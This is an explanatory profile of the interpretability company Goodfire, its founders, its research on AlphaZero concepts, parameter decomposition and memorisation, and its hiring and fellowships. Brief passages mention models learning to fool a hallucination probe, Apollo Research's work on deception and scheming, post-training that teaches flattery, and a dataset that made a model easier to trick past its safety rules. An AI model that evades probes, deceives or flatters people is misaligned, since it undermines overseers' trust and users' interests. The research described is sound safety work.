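# Goodfire's research team: its growth, its leaders and where they came from

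## Tom McGrath and the growth of the research team

Goodfire, a San Francisco company, studies how neural networks work internally. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in June 2024, according to Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose. Its business is applying its methods to other organisations' AI models, and its partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a non-profit that does biological research. By early 2026 it had about 40 people and a valuation of $1.25 billion. Of the three founders, only McGrath had worked as a researcher in the field.

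### The basic ideas

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns any input into an output. As the network processes each input, it also computes intermediate numbers called activations. Anyone who has the network can read all of these numbers, but reading them explains very little because no engineer chose them. Mechanistic interpretability ("interpretability" for short) is research that explains a network's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it.

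In August 2024 McGrath explained on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, why trying to understand a network by studying single neurons, its small units, mostly fails. One neuron in an image network might respond to both car wheels and cat ears. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A feature is a pattern in the activations that seems to stand for one concept. McGrath took some encouragement from neurons responding to two or three things rather than to everything, since that suggests a code that researchers can untangle.

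Researchers began to untangle it at scale with the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to split activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found one feature that stood for the Golden Gate Bridge. When its researchers held that feature at an artificially high level, Claude's answers kept returning to the bridge, which showed that the feature affected what the model wrote. A newer approach, parameter decomposition, splits the network's parameters, rather than its activations, into simple parts that each do one job.

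Much of the early progress came from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. McGrath came from Google DeepMind.

### Three founders, one researcher

Ho founded RippleMatch, a recruiting start-up, in 2016, and Balsam was its founding engineer. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that he led the work of adding generative AI to RippleMatch's product and found it hard to engineer with a system when nobody could see how it worked. He decided that reducing the risks of AI was the only thing worth working on. Ho had reached the same view, and they gave notice within a week of each other in 2023. They then read about interpretability and talked to people in the field. McGrath, meanwhile, had written a document about an interpretability business that contained many of the same ideas, and mutual contacts introduced him to Ho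 and Balsam.

McGrath moved towards machine learning after a PhD in applied mathematics and statistics. He joined DeepMind's safety team in 2019 and, as he put it on the podcast, "fell in love with doing interpretability research" there. He also has a profile at MATS, a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, some of them at Goodfire. According to the profile, he has also worked on the science of training data, the quality of the human feedback that developers use to train language models, and the evaluation of general-purpose agents. One of his language-model projects concerned the "Hydra effect", in which later layers of a model partly make up for a layer that researchers have disabled.

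Sources disagree about McGrath's role at DeepMind and when he left. When Goodfire announced its first funding, Deng (2024) wrote in *Goodfire raises $7M seed* that he had founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Contrary Research says he co-founded the team and left Google in March 2024. McGrath claimed neither title on the podcast or in his profile, and he gave his departure date as 2023 on the podcast and "late 2023" in the profile. His own date is more reliable. Contrary Research may have confused his departure with his arrival at South Park Commons, a San Francisco community for technologists where he spent the following months deciding what to do next. "Co-founded" is the more cautious description of his role, and Goodfire itself wrote in 2026 only that he had led a research team.

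### What AlphaZero knew about chess

His best-known work at DeepMind concerns AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath and his co-authors tested whether human chess concepts had formed inside it anyway. They used a method called probing, in which they fitted a simple formula to predict a given concept from the network's activations. Many concepts could be predicted this way, and they became predictable at roughly the stage of training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was also developing fast. They ended the paper by asking whether researchers could go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new.

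Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, took up that question, with McGrath among the authors. Their method depends on how AlphaZero picks a move. A network evaluates the position and proposes moves, and a search then plays out many continuations. For each position the search yields one line of play that AlphaZero prefers and several worse ones. The authors assumed that some concept accounts for the preference and looked for it as a direction in the activations. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations at step t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those at step t of a worse line. The concept is then the vector v that solves

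minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

The condition requires the concept to be at least as present along the preferred line as along the worse one. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small removes irrelevant information. A vector of zeros meets the condition as written, so a working version has to exclude it. The researchers tested the approach on labelled human concepts. In the layer they relied on most, the ordering held for 99% of unseen cases when the concept was the presence of a particular piece, 92% for a set of strategic themes, and only 76% for concepts taken from the conventional chess engine Stockfish.

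A probe can find a concept that the network represents but never uses. To check for this, the researchers pushed AlphaZero's activations in the direction of a concept and had it solve puzzles about that concept. Its results improved, most of all for the concepts that had scored best on unseen cases.

Most of the candidate concepts were useless for teaching, and two filters removed them. The first tested whether another machine could learn the concept. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time, trained it on positions that exemplified the concept, and measured its agreement on new positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second tested novelty by comparing how well each concept could be rebuilt from the activations produced by human games and from those produced by AlphaZero's games. It removed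 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every thousand candidates.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts. One had a rating between 2600 and 2700 and the others between 2700 and 2800, which puts them among the strongest players in the world. Each first solved puzzles built on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

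| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles over all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four improved, but the tests were small. Each player's 36 or 48 puzzles were split over three stages, leaving only 12 or 16 in each test. The fourth player went from six correct answers to seven, and the four together went from 13 out of 52 to 24. The puzzles before and after also differed, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their difficulty may have varied. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's lines. It is good evidence that strong players can learn something from a concept found in this way, but only weak evidence of how much they learn.

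The players' comments are in some ways more persuasive than the scores. In one position a grandmaster developed his bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, and in one continuation this makes a queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". He solved none of the four puzzles on that concept beforehand and two of four afterwards. The players did not learn another concept, playing for space while a pawn down. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles on it missed the move in a later one. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, which the researchers attributed to habit.

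*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, appeared in a journal in March 2025. By then McGrath was affiliated with Goodfire.

### From chess to a research programme

McGrath started a company because he wanted to know what interpretability is good for and thought a business would be the best test. For months the office was a windowless room at South Park Commons, according to *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire's post announcing its 2026 funding. The post presents the chess study as the first proof of concept for one half of the business, extracting scientific knowledge from models that outperform human experts.

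The clearest successor to the chess work is a project with Prima Mente, a company that trained a model on DNA fragments from blood and used it to predict Alzheimer's disease. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an early 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam said his team had found that the model's predictions rested overwhelmingly on the length of the fragments. Fragment length had been used to detect cancer but not, he said, in work on Alzheimer's. As in the chess study, people then tested the idea without the network it came from. A very simple statistical model based on fragment length recovered much of the original's performance, and it did better than earlier methods on a separate group of patients. Balsam called the work a pilot study that needs more patients.

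As chief scientist, McGrath has also moved the company's research away from the tool it started with. He led its first two publications, which applied SAEs to versions of Llama, Meta's openly available language model. By 2026 he was arguing that SAE features give a fragmentary picture. If a model represents numbers as points along a spiral in its activations, an SAE might find a feature for "about five", which is weakly active at three, strongest at five and fading at six. It would find other features for other stretches of the spiral, but it would not show that they form a spiral. Similarly, an SAE can list seven unrelated features for the days of the week where the model has arranged them roughly in a circle. This matters to McGrath partly for a practical reason, which is that someone who wants to change how a model handles dates does not want to correct each day separately as it turns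 up in the training data.

That kind of correction is part of what Goodfire calls intentional design, the use of interpretability to shape what a model learns during training. In the first demonstration, the company trained a language model using a probe that detects hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, and reported that this halved them. Because the model could learn to fool the probe, Goodfire's researchers ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, hoping that telling the truth would be easier to learn than evasion. McGrath and Balsam agreed in the interview that such methods are immature and probably should not yet be used to train frontier models.

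### Money and people

Goodfire's funding rounds are the easiest way to date its growth. In August 2024, two months after its founding, the company announced a $7 million seed round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. Menlo Ventures led a $50 million Series A in April 2025. Anthropic also took part, and *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* listed expanding research as one use of the money. A $150 million Series B led by B Capital followed on 5 February 2026 at a $1.25 billion valuation, bringing the total for the three rounds to $207 million.

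Headcount is much less certain. In the early 2026 interview, the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, who has a very small investment in Goodfire, said "I think 40 people", and neither founder corrected him. TrueUp, which tracks jobs at technology companies, also listed 40 employees about four months after the Series B. Either the company barely grew in the months after its largest round, or one of the two figures was out of date. There is no reliable figure for how many of the 40 are researchers. TrueUp classed two of Goodfire's 17 open jobs as research, two as artificial intelligence and four as marketing, but vacancies are a poor guide to who already works there.

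*Research*, Goodfire's dated list of its papers and posts, gives a better idea of how the research side has grown. It has two entries for 2024, 16 for 2025 and 18 for 2026 up to 11 June. McGrath is first author of both 2024 entries, while the 2026 entries have 15 different first authors. Some of them may be outside collaborators, but the research no longer depends on one founder. Asked how Goodfire competes with the frontier labs for people, McGrath pointed to its mission and scientific culture, and said that good researchers know other good researchers, who want to work with them.

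The same list doesn't reliably show who has left, because most entries give only one surname followed by "et al." Liv Gorton, who led the company's early work on a DNA model, last appears as a lead author in August 2025, and Nam Nguyen, another early author, in October 2025, but both may still work at Goodfire.

It is also unclear whether anyone besides McGrath came from DeepMind. Goodfire says its team includes "founding members of interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI", but doesn't name them. That description would be true even if it referred only to McGrath and Nick Cammarata, who had worked on interpretability at OpenAI.

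## The researchers who came from Apollo Research

In the first half of 2025, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq moved together to Goodfire from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They began their work on parameter decomposition at Apollo and have continued it at Goodfire.

### Why they left Apollo

Sharkey and several colleagues started Apollo in 2023. His team worked on interpretability, hoping to detect deception from a model's internal computations instead of relying on its answers.

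As late as December 2024, Apollo planned to expand that team. Its *18-month update* (2024) said that most interpretability research followed the same directions as the frontier labs. Apollo's leaders thought the field needed an organisation outside the labs to improve its methods and look for flaws in them, and they wanted Apollo to become that organisation. But they did not have the money for it. Apollo had enough to run for about nine months and was still looking for donors who would commit recurring seven-figure sums. Fundraising took up much of its leaders' time, and they wanted to pay "less uncompetitive salaries".

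Soon afterwards Apollo decided to concentrate on evaluations, its tests of how AI models behave. In August 2025, Sharkey said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* that everyone agreed this was the right step, but that it left his team "a bit in the lurch". He described it as a choice about focus, though the shortage of long-term funding probably contributed. Apollo's *Apollo Update May 2026* covers teams for scheming research (on models secretly pursuing their own aims), monitoring and governance, but none for interpretability.

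Sharkey already knew Goodfire well because he had introduced McGrath to Ho. He said he did this "maybe 6 months" before Apollo's decision, but the gap was longer and may have been closer to a year, since Goodfire was founded in June 2024 and Apollo was still planning to expand its interpretability work in mid-December.

Money also made Goodfire attractive. Labenz, the podcast's host, suggested that the $50 million Series A must have helped, since this research needs a lot of computing power and Apollo depended on philanthropy. Sharkey agreed "100%". He said three people moved to Goodfire. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, who wrote the team's main paper on parameter decomposition with those three, did not move.

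### From activations to parameters

Sharkey helped develop SAEs, the method he later turned away from. Before Apollo, he was a research engineer at Conjecture, another AI safety company, where he worked on SAEs as a way to deal with superposition, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*. The posts he wrote or shared in early 2024 were still about repairing SAEs. By August 2024, he and his collaborators were arguing that the features an SAE finds are not basic units, because another SAE can break them into smaller ones.

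He objected that larger SAEs trained on the same network find more and narrower features without converging on one right set, a problem researchers call feature splitting. He also objected that SAEs don't explain how features are arranged, such as the rough circle of weekdays that McGrath described, and that a list of features doesn't show how the network computed them. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a post that accompanied the team's 2025 paper, compares this approach to studying a program by watching its variables while it runs, without reading the source code.

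On the podcast, Sharkey gave an example to show why this matters. Suppose a network labels pictures of cats, and a researcher finds one group of activations for cats in one position and another group for cats in a different position. The pictures do differ, but the network may treat both groups simply as cats. To find out, the researcher has to look at what the network computes from those activations, which depends on the parameters.

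Bushnaq came to the same idea from theory. He has a PhD in physics, and at Apollo he studied the mathematics of how networks learn. Sharkey said in Daniel Filan's podcast episode *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that the team's first method combined his own doubts about SAEs with Bushnaq's ideas about a foundation for taking networks apart.

### The first method

Apollo's December 2024 update reported that the team had spent six months on the method. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, published it in January as Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). They start by writing all of a network's parameters as one long list of numbers, θ. They then look for components P₁, P₂ and so on, each a list of the same length, that satisfy three conditions:

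- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original parameters, so that θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few components as possible for any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component involves as little computation as possible.

Without the simplicity condition, a single component identical to the whole network would be a valid but useless solution. It would add up to the network correctly, and the network would need only that one component for any input.

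The paper illustrates the aim with a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. Many neurons in several layers may help store it, but a single component could still hold all the relevant parameters. Removing that component should change the output only when the input calls for the fact.

To find the components, APD runs the network on an input and estimates how much each component contributed to the output. These estimates, called attributions, come from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a parameter changed slightly. APD then runs the network again with only the few components that have the highest attributions, and adjusts them until the output matches the original.

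Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks small enough that they knew the right answer in advance. One is trained to compress five numbers, most of them usually zero, into two and then recover the original five. Its matrix W has two rows and five columns, and each column is the direction in which the network stores one of the inputs. The five directions share a two-dimensional space, so this is a very small case of superposition. The right answer is five components, each containing one column of W and zeros elsewhere. Standard matrix factorisation methods cannot find it because they give at most two parts for a matrix of this shape.

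APD found all five. The directions were almost exactly right, with an average similarity of 0.998 out of 1, but the columns were about 11% too short. The result was also fragile, and the researchers had to adjust the method just for this network.

### Removing pieces at random

APD had faults that ruled it out for real models. Each component was as large as the whole network, so a thousand components would take a thousand times the memory. Researchers had to choose in advance how many components an input should need, which they would not normally know. Gradients can also mislead about how important a component is. Labenz gave the example of a component that already works as well as it can. Small changes to it make almost no difference, so it looks unimportant.

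Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems in June 2025. Their method, SPD, splits each of the network's weight matrices W (the tables that hold most of its parameters) into a sum of much smaller pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ

Each U and V is a column of numbers, and each product UVᵀ is a rank-one matrix. Multiplying the incoming activations by this matrix gives a vector in the direction U, scaled by how far the activations point in the direction V. There can be more of these rank-one matrices than the original matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

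SPD then has to work out which pieces an input needs. A small extra network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1, and SPD multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays whole. If its importance is 0, the piece may shrink by any amount or vanish. Training adjusts the pieces and the importance scores so that the output stays the same despite these random cuts. Giving every piece an importance of 1 would achieve that trivially, so training also penalises high scores. Goodfire compares the procedure to Jenga, the game in which players pull blocks from a tower without making it fall.

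On the toy network with five inputs, the researchers gave SPD 20 pieces. Five matched the five directions, without APD's shrinkage, and the other fifteen fell to almost zero. SPD also gave the right answer in a deeper toy network, where the relevant computations spanned three layers and APD had been unreliable. SPD still needed some tuning, and researchers still had to group the pieces into larger mechanisms, which was easy only because they already knew the answer.

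Goodfire published SPD, but Bushnaq and Braun did the work mainly at Apollo, according to a footnote, and Goodfire thanked Apollo for much of the groundwork. SPD is therefore better evidence of what Goodfire gained by hiring the team than of what the team could do with Goodfire's resources.

### A small language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which Goodfire published in May 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues took apart a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The model is tiny by commercial standards, but they had trained it on ordinary text and did not know in advance what they would find.

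They called the new method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. Random cuts rarely find the most damaging combination. For example, two pieces might push the output in opposite directions, so that removing both changes nothing but removing only one does harm. VPD therefore adds a search for the combination of cuts that damages the output most, and trains the pieces so that even those cuts do little damage. It also penalizes pieces that are needed too often, because a single piece can end up doing two unrelated jobs.

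The researchers split 24 matrices into 38,912 possible pieces, of which about 10,000 were used. On average, the model needed 205 pieces at each position in a text, or about 2% of those in use. To see how much of the model's ability the pieces captured, they measured its error at predicting text when it used the pieces, then worked out how far through its original training it had first done equally well.

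| Pieces left in the model | Prediction error | Equivalent share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces cut by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column shows how much these seemingly small increases in error matter. With only the pieces that VPD marks as needed, the model predicts text about as well as it did an eighth of the way through training. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an SAE replacing one layer of GPT-4 scored 10% on the same measure, but they caution that the two models may not be comparable.

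The evidence on feature splitting is stronger. The team ran VPD with between half and four times its usual number of available pieces, and the number in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000. When they ran the same test on transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate what a layer does, the number of features grew almost in proportion to the space available. Feature splitting was one of Sharkey's main complaints about SAEs, and VPD seems to avoid the problem on this model.

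VPD also worked on attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one word to another. Attention layers have several units called heads, which researchers usually study one at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece involved in attention to recent words, and removing it sharply reduced that attention in every head that had shown it. The computation was spread across heads, so studying any single head would have captured only part of it.

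### What the pieces explain

One experiment used the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. The researchers found that six pieces were enough to produce that prediction. Four carry the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six, the probability rose to 90%.

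When the researchers searched for the most damaging cuts to the remaining pieces, the prediction's probability fell below 0.05%. Those pieces clearly mattered, partly because some of them suppress other predictions. An explanation that held up much better under this search needed 150 pieces, and even then the probability dropped to 44%. Many interpretability studies identify the important parts of a network by switching off everything else at once, and Bushnaq and colleagues think a large share of those studies have the same weakness.

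They also tried to change the model by hand. They found a piece of it that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley face, and altered that piece's output direction so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects. They compared it with LoRA, a standard way of retraining a model with little compute. With 947 examples, LoRA made the same change and disturbed the rest of the model less than the hand edit did. With only ten, it did better on nearby text but worse across the whole dataset. The researchers acknowledge that they picked a favourable case and suggest that editing by hand may be most useful where training examples are scarce.

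The main technical weakness they report is that VPD withstands only a limited search for damaging cuts. They measured damage by how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, on a scale where 0 means no change and deleting every weight matrix scores about 67. A 20-step search raised the score to 0.8, and a 320-step search raised it to 40, so removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces wrecks the model. They don't think complete resistance is desirable, because an extreme search can exploit random noise, but they expect that much more resistance is achievable and don't know how much is enough.

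They also say they have not yet reverse-engineered the model. Their diagrams show which pieces influenced which others on a particular sentence, but nobody could calculate the output from a diagram alone. They lack a principled measure of how simple a piece is. They could check their answers on the toy networks, but here they must rely on indirect tests. Nobody has yet tried the method on a model close to the size of a commercial one.

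### The group in London

The 2026 work had eight authors, four of them at Goodfire: the three from Apollo and Oliver Clive-Griffin. Clive-Griffin designed the network that scores each piece's importance, ran the codebase with Braun, and worked on the emoticon edit with Bushnaq. Bart Bussmann, Nathan Hu and Michael Ivanitskiy took part through MATS. Bussmann ran the comparison with transcoders, Hu improved the training method, and Ivanitskiy developed a way to group pieces into larger components. Linda Linsefors, an independent researcher, helped with the search for damaging cuts with a grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

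Sharkey works from London, where he and Bushnaq mentor MATS fellows. An earlier description of his projects, MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, presented SPD to applicants as ready for language models. The newer one is about a harder problem, finding the shortest possible description of what a network does. Sharkey and Bushnaq are "not yet confident" that a list of pieces is the right kind of description. They think part of the answer may lie in the curved shapes that activations form, the same shapes McGrath found missing from SAEs.

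## Researchers from universities, and the fellowship

By October 2025 Goodfire had also hired several researchers from universities. When it advertised a fellowship that month, it named senior staff and their research topics. The staff included Atticus Geiger, Ekdeep Singh Lubana, Jack Merullo, Michael Pearce and Owen Lewis. Goodfire did not give their start dates, so the last column below shows when each first appears in its announcements or list of research. Some may have joined earlier.

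| Researcher | Background | Topic at Goodfire | There by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atticus Geiger | PhD in linguistics, Stanford, 2023 | Causal analysis | October 2025 |
| Ekdeep Singh Lubana | PhD in electrical engineering and computer science, Michigan, 2024; then Harvard | How representations change | October 2025 |
| Jack Merullo | Doctoral research at Brown | Memorisation and generalisation | October 2025 |
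| Michael Pearce | PhD in theoretical physics, Stanford | Scientific models | August 2025 |
| Owen Lewis | Unclear | "Other directions" | August 2025 |

Lewis may not belong in this group, since it is unclear whether he came from a university. Lewis, Geiger, Lubana and Merullo were still at Goodfire in October 2026, when they co-wrote *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* with Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026). Pearce last led a Goodfire publication in April 2026.

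### Causes, representations and training data

Geiger studies what makes an explanation of a network correct. He argues that a good explanation is a simple algorithm that faithfully summarises the network's complicated computations, a view that *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out in full. Researchers can test such an explanation by changing the network's activations. Suppose they think a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third. They run it on 4, 5, 6 and save the activations that supposedly hold the sum of 4 and 5. Then they run it on 1, 2, 3 and replace the corresponding activations with the saved ones. If the explanation is right, the network should output 12, because it is adding 9 and 3.

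Geiger gave his affiliation in that paper as the Pr(Ai)²R Group, a research group he leads. On his website he still describes himself as its principal investigator and doesn't mention Goodfire, so he may hold both posts or may not have updated the site.

Lubana studied how AI models suddenly acquire new abilities, and why attempts to fix their weaknesses after training fall short, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Ekdeep Singh Lubana*. At Goodfire he works on how a model's representations change, for example as it reads a long prompt. Goodfire also gave three guest lectures on some of its research in Surya Ganguli's interpretability course at Stanford in autumn 2025, according to its *Stanford Guest Lectures*.

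Goodfire says its staff include "professors on leave" but does not name them. The most likely candidate is Leon Bergen, whose UCSD Profiles page describes him as an associate professor of linguistics at the University of California, San Diego. He led a Goodfire publication in June 2026, but there is no confirmation that he is on leave. The plural "professors" implies at least one other, whose identity is unclear.

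Bergen and Lubana were both core contributors to a project on post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour, often by showing it which of two answers people prefer. The danger is that the preferred answers share some unwanted trait, such as flattery, and the model learns that too. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used SAE features to look for such traits before training starts. A developer who finds one can then reduce the reward r for an answer y to a prompt x:

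r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λs(x, y),

where s measures how strongly the answer shows the trait and λ sets the size of the correction. The model then gains less, or nothing, from showing it.

To test this and three other remedies, the researchers planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the prompts in a training set. The remedies substantially reduced the traits, although removing the offending words from the training data worked less reliably for broad traits. The researchers also found a problem that nobody had planted in Dolci, a widely used open dataset of preferences. Training on it made a model easier to trick into breaking its safety rules.

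### Separating memorisation from reasoning

Merullo's first lead-author paper on Goodfire's list was *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). In it, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried to separate the parameters that a model uses to recite its training data from those it uses more generally. Recitation raises copyright and privacy problems. According to Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book when given only its opening words.

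Three of the four authors had already worked on parts of the problem. Merullo had studied how the frequency of facts in training data affects how models represent them. Lewis had co-written a paper on where models store memorised paragraphs, and Bushnaq, from the Apollo group, had co-written one on using the loss landscape for interpretability.

The loss is the model's prediction error, and its curvature measures how sharply that error bends as the parameters move in a given direction. Earlier research had found high curvature around individual memorised examples, because a small change to the relevant parameters stops the model reciting them. When Merullo and colleagues averaged over many examples, the pattern reversed, and low average curvature became a sign of memorisation. Each memorised passage depends on its own directions, so changing one affects few examples and barely moves the average,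 while directions that many inputs share still matter.

An exact calculation would be far too large, so the team used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W, they recorded the activations a going in and the gradients g on the output side, over about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words). They averaged these into two smaller matrices:

A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ.

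The eigenvectors of a matrix like these are its natural axes, and each has an eigenvalue that measures the strength of the data along it. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of A, and uᵢ and λᵢ those of G. The original matrix is then a sum of rank-one pieces:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

The curvature along each piece is roughly λᵢμⱼ. The edit keeps the pieces with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest. SPD also splits matrices into rank-one pieces, but it finds them by training, whereas this method calculates them directly.

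The team tested the edit on two sizes of OLMo-2, a language model whose public training data let them find passages it had memorised. They gave the model 64 tokens of a passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 48. They also tested it on the last eight tokens of famous historical quotations. In the larger, 7-billion-parameter model, they edited three layers and kept 60% of the curvature in the matrices they changed.

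They compared the edit with two alternatives. The first, BalancedSubnet, trains a model to forget a given list of passages. The second, singular value decomposition (SVD), is a standard way to split a matrix and uses no information about curvature. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Edit | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
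|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| | SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| | Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 1 billion parameters | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| | SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |
| | Curvature | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |

The curvature edit clearly beat BalancedSubnet on the quotations, which were not on BalancedSubnet's list of passages to forget. Its advantage over SVD is less certain. The evidence for it comes more from the smaller model, because SVD did almost as well on the larger one, with slightly better perplexity. The edit raised the larger model's perplexity by 20%, and it raised the smaller model's perplexity more than BalancedSubnet did.

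The team repeated the experiment on an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its images, which it could learn only by memorising them. The edit cut its recall of those labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. It also raised the classifier's accuracy from 10.5% to 66.5% on the true labels of the same images, and from 67.0% to 71.7% on new images. The same kind of classifier reached 77.2% on new images when trained on correct labels.

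The language model also lost some of its ability in mathematics and in recalling facts. It kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a source text, but only 74–86% on recalling facts without a source and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before and reached the right sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. Recall of rare facts declined more than recall of common ones. Accuracy in matching chief executives to their companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed.

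Merullo and colleagues can't yet explain why the model lost arithmetic ability. It may have memorised sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use, and either would show up as low curvature. They don't claim to have erased the memorised text, which may well return after further training. The edit doesn't require a list of memorised passages, but they used one to choose which layers to change. Goodfire calls the method "not yet mature".

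### The fellowship

Goodfire announced the fellowship on 9 October 2025, according to its blog. The company planned to take "several" people in two tracks, one for researchers and one for research engineers. They would work full time in its San Francisco office for three months, each collaborating with a senior researcher, and finish with a co-authored paper, a product or infrastructure. Goodfire offered "competitive" pay, without giving a figure, and covered computing costs. Exceptional fellows could move into permanent research jobs. Applications closed on 31 October for a start that autumn.

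In *Research Engineering Fellow*, Goodfire asked applicants to the engineering track for at least five years' experience and described the job as turning research methods into reliable services for users. Fellows needed permission to work in the United States, and Goodfire would sponsor visas only in exceptional cases.

Goodfire also advertised a smaller fellowship, *Research Fellow (All Teams)*, which would last one to two months and take at least 20 hours a week, in the office or remotely. Fellows would carry out an assigned project and help write a blog post about it. This version was more openly a trial for a job, as the company called it a "pathway to a full-time role" and strongly preferred people who could start full time straight afterwards.

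The smaller scheme probably came first. Its advert gives Goodfire's total funding as $57 million, while the engineering advert gives $59 million. A job board dates Goodfire's *Research Fellow* (2025) to 5 May, five months before the autumn announcement. But that advert requires in-person work and a research report, so it may describe another version of the scheme or be a later rewrite.

At least one fellow got a permanent job. A neuroscientist and former postdoctoral researcher at Harvard began a fellowship at Goodfire in September 2025 and became a full-time research scientist in November, working on scientific models. She started before Goodfire announced the three-month programme, and the two months between her start and her hiring fit the shorter programme better.

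Goodfire has not published the names of the autumn fellows, how many it took, what they produced or how many it hired. It had not announced a second cohort on its blog by late February 2026. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its own fellowship since early 2025 and that over 65% of them have published work from it. Goodfire is a much smaller company and should not be expected to match those numbers, but without any figures it is impossible to judge how well its programme worked.

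University researchers were still working with Goodfire a year later. The October 2026 paper lists six people affiliated with both Goodfire and a university (the University of Southern California, MIT, Northeastern, Stanford or Harvard). One of them, Amir Zur, had earlier worked with Geiger at the Pr(Ai)²R Group. The paper does not identify any of them as fellows, and they may have been interns or visiting students.

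Its first author, Matthew Finlayson, has a US government fellowship for his PhD. Finlayson and colleagues studied why language models keep writing coherent text after researchers alter the models' activations. They found that activations from ordinary text sit in separate "basins", regions that the model's layers pull nearby activations towards. Pushing an activation from the English basin into the Chinese one made the model more likely to continue in Chinese. They used this finding to choose the strength of the push separately for each word. On text unlike the examples used for tuning, the model produced Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength.

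### MATS as a second route

MATS gives Goodfire another way to work with new researchers before deciding whether to hire them. For summer 2026, MATS planned to have 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Research projects would run from June to August, with extensions of six months or more for some fellows.

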